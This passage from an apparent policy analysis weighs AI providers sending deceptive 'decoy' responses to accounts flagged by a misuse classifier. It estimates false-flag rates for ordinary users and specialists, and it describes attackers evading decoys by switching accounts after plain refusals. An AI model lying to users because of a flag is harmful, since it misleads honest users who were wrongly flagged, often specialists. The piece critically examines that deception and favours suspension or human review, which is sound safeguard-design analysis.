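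A provider that still wanted to use decoys could send them only to accounts it has flagged repeatedly, for example after three flags within 20 requests. If 0.1% of an ordinary user's requests are flagged by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of three mistaken flags in a given set of 20 requests is about one in a million. Among a million such users each sending 1,000 requests a month, about 50 or more would still qualify for decoys every month. Without the rule, the same users would receive about a million decoys a month.

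The rule protects specialists much less. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of a toxicologist's requests, the chance of at least three flags in 20 requests is 32%. The classifier's errors aren't independent either, because the toxicologist's requests all concern the same subject. Requiring a higher confidence score wouldn't necessarily help, since a classifier can give a high score to legitimate work of an unfamiliar kind. Specialists would need verified access before the rule was applied to them.

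Attackers can also exploit the delay by changing accounts after the two plain refusals that come before any decoy, so someone with a large network of fraudulent accounts might never receive one. By the time a provider is sure enough of misuse to justify lying to a user, it also has grounds to suspend the account. Attackers learn from a suspension that they have been caught, but an honest user can see a suspension and challenge it. Decoys are easier to defend when a person has reviewed the evidence and the provider has a specific reason to keep a confirmed attacker occupied, such as gaining time to trace related accounts.
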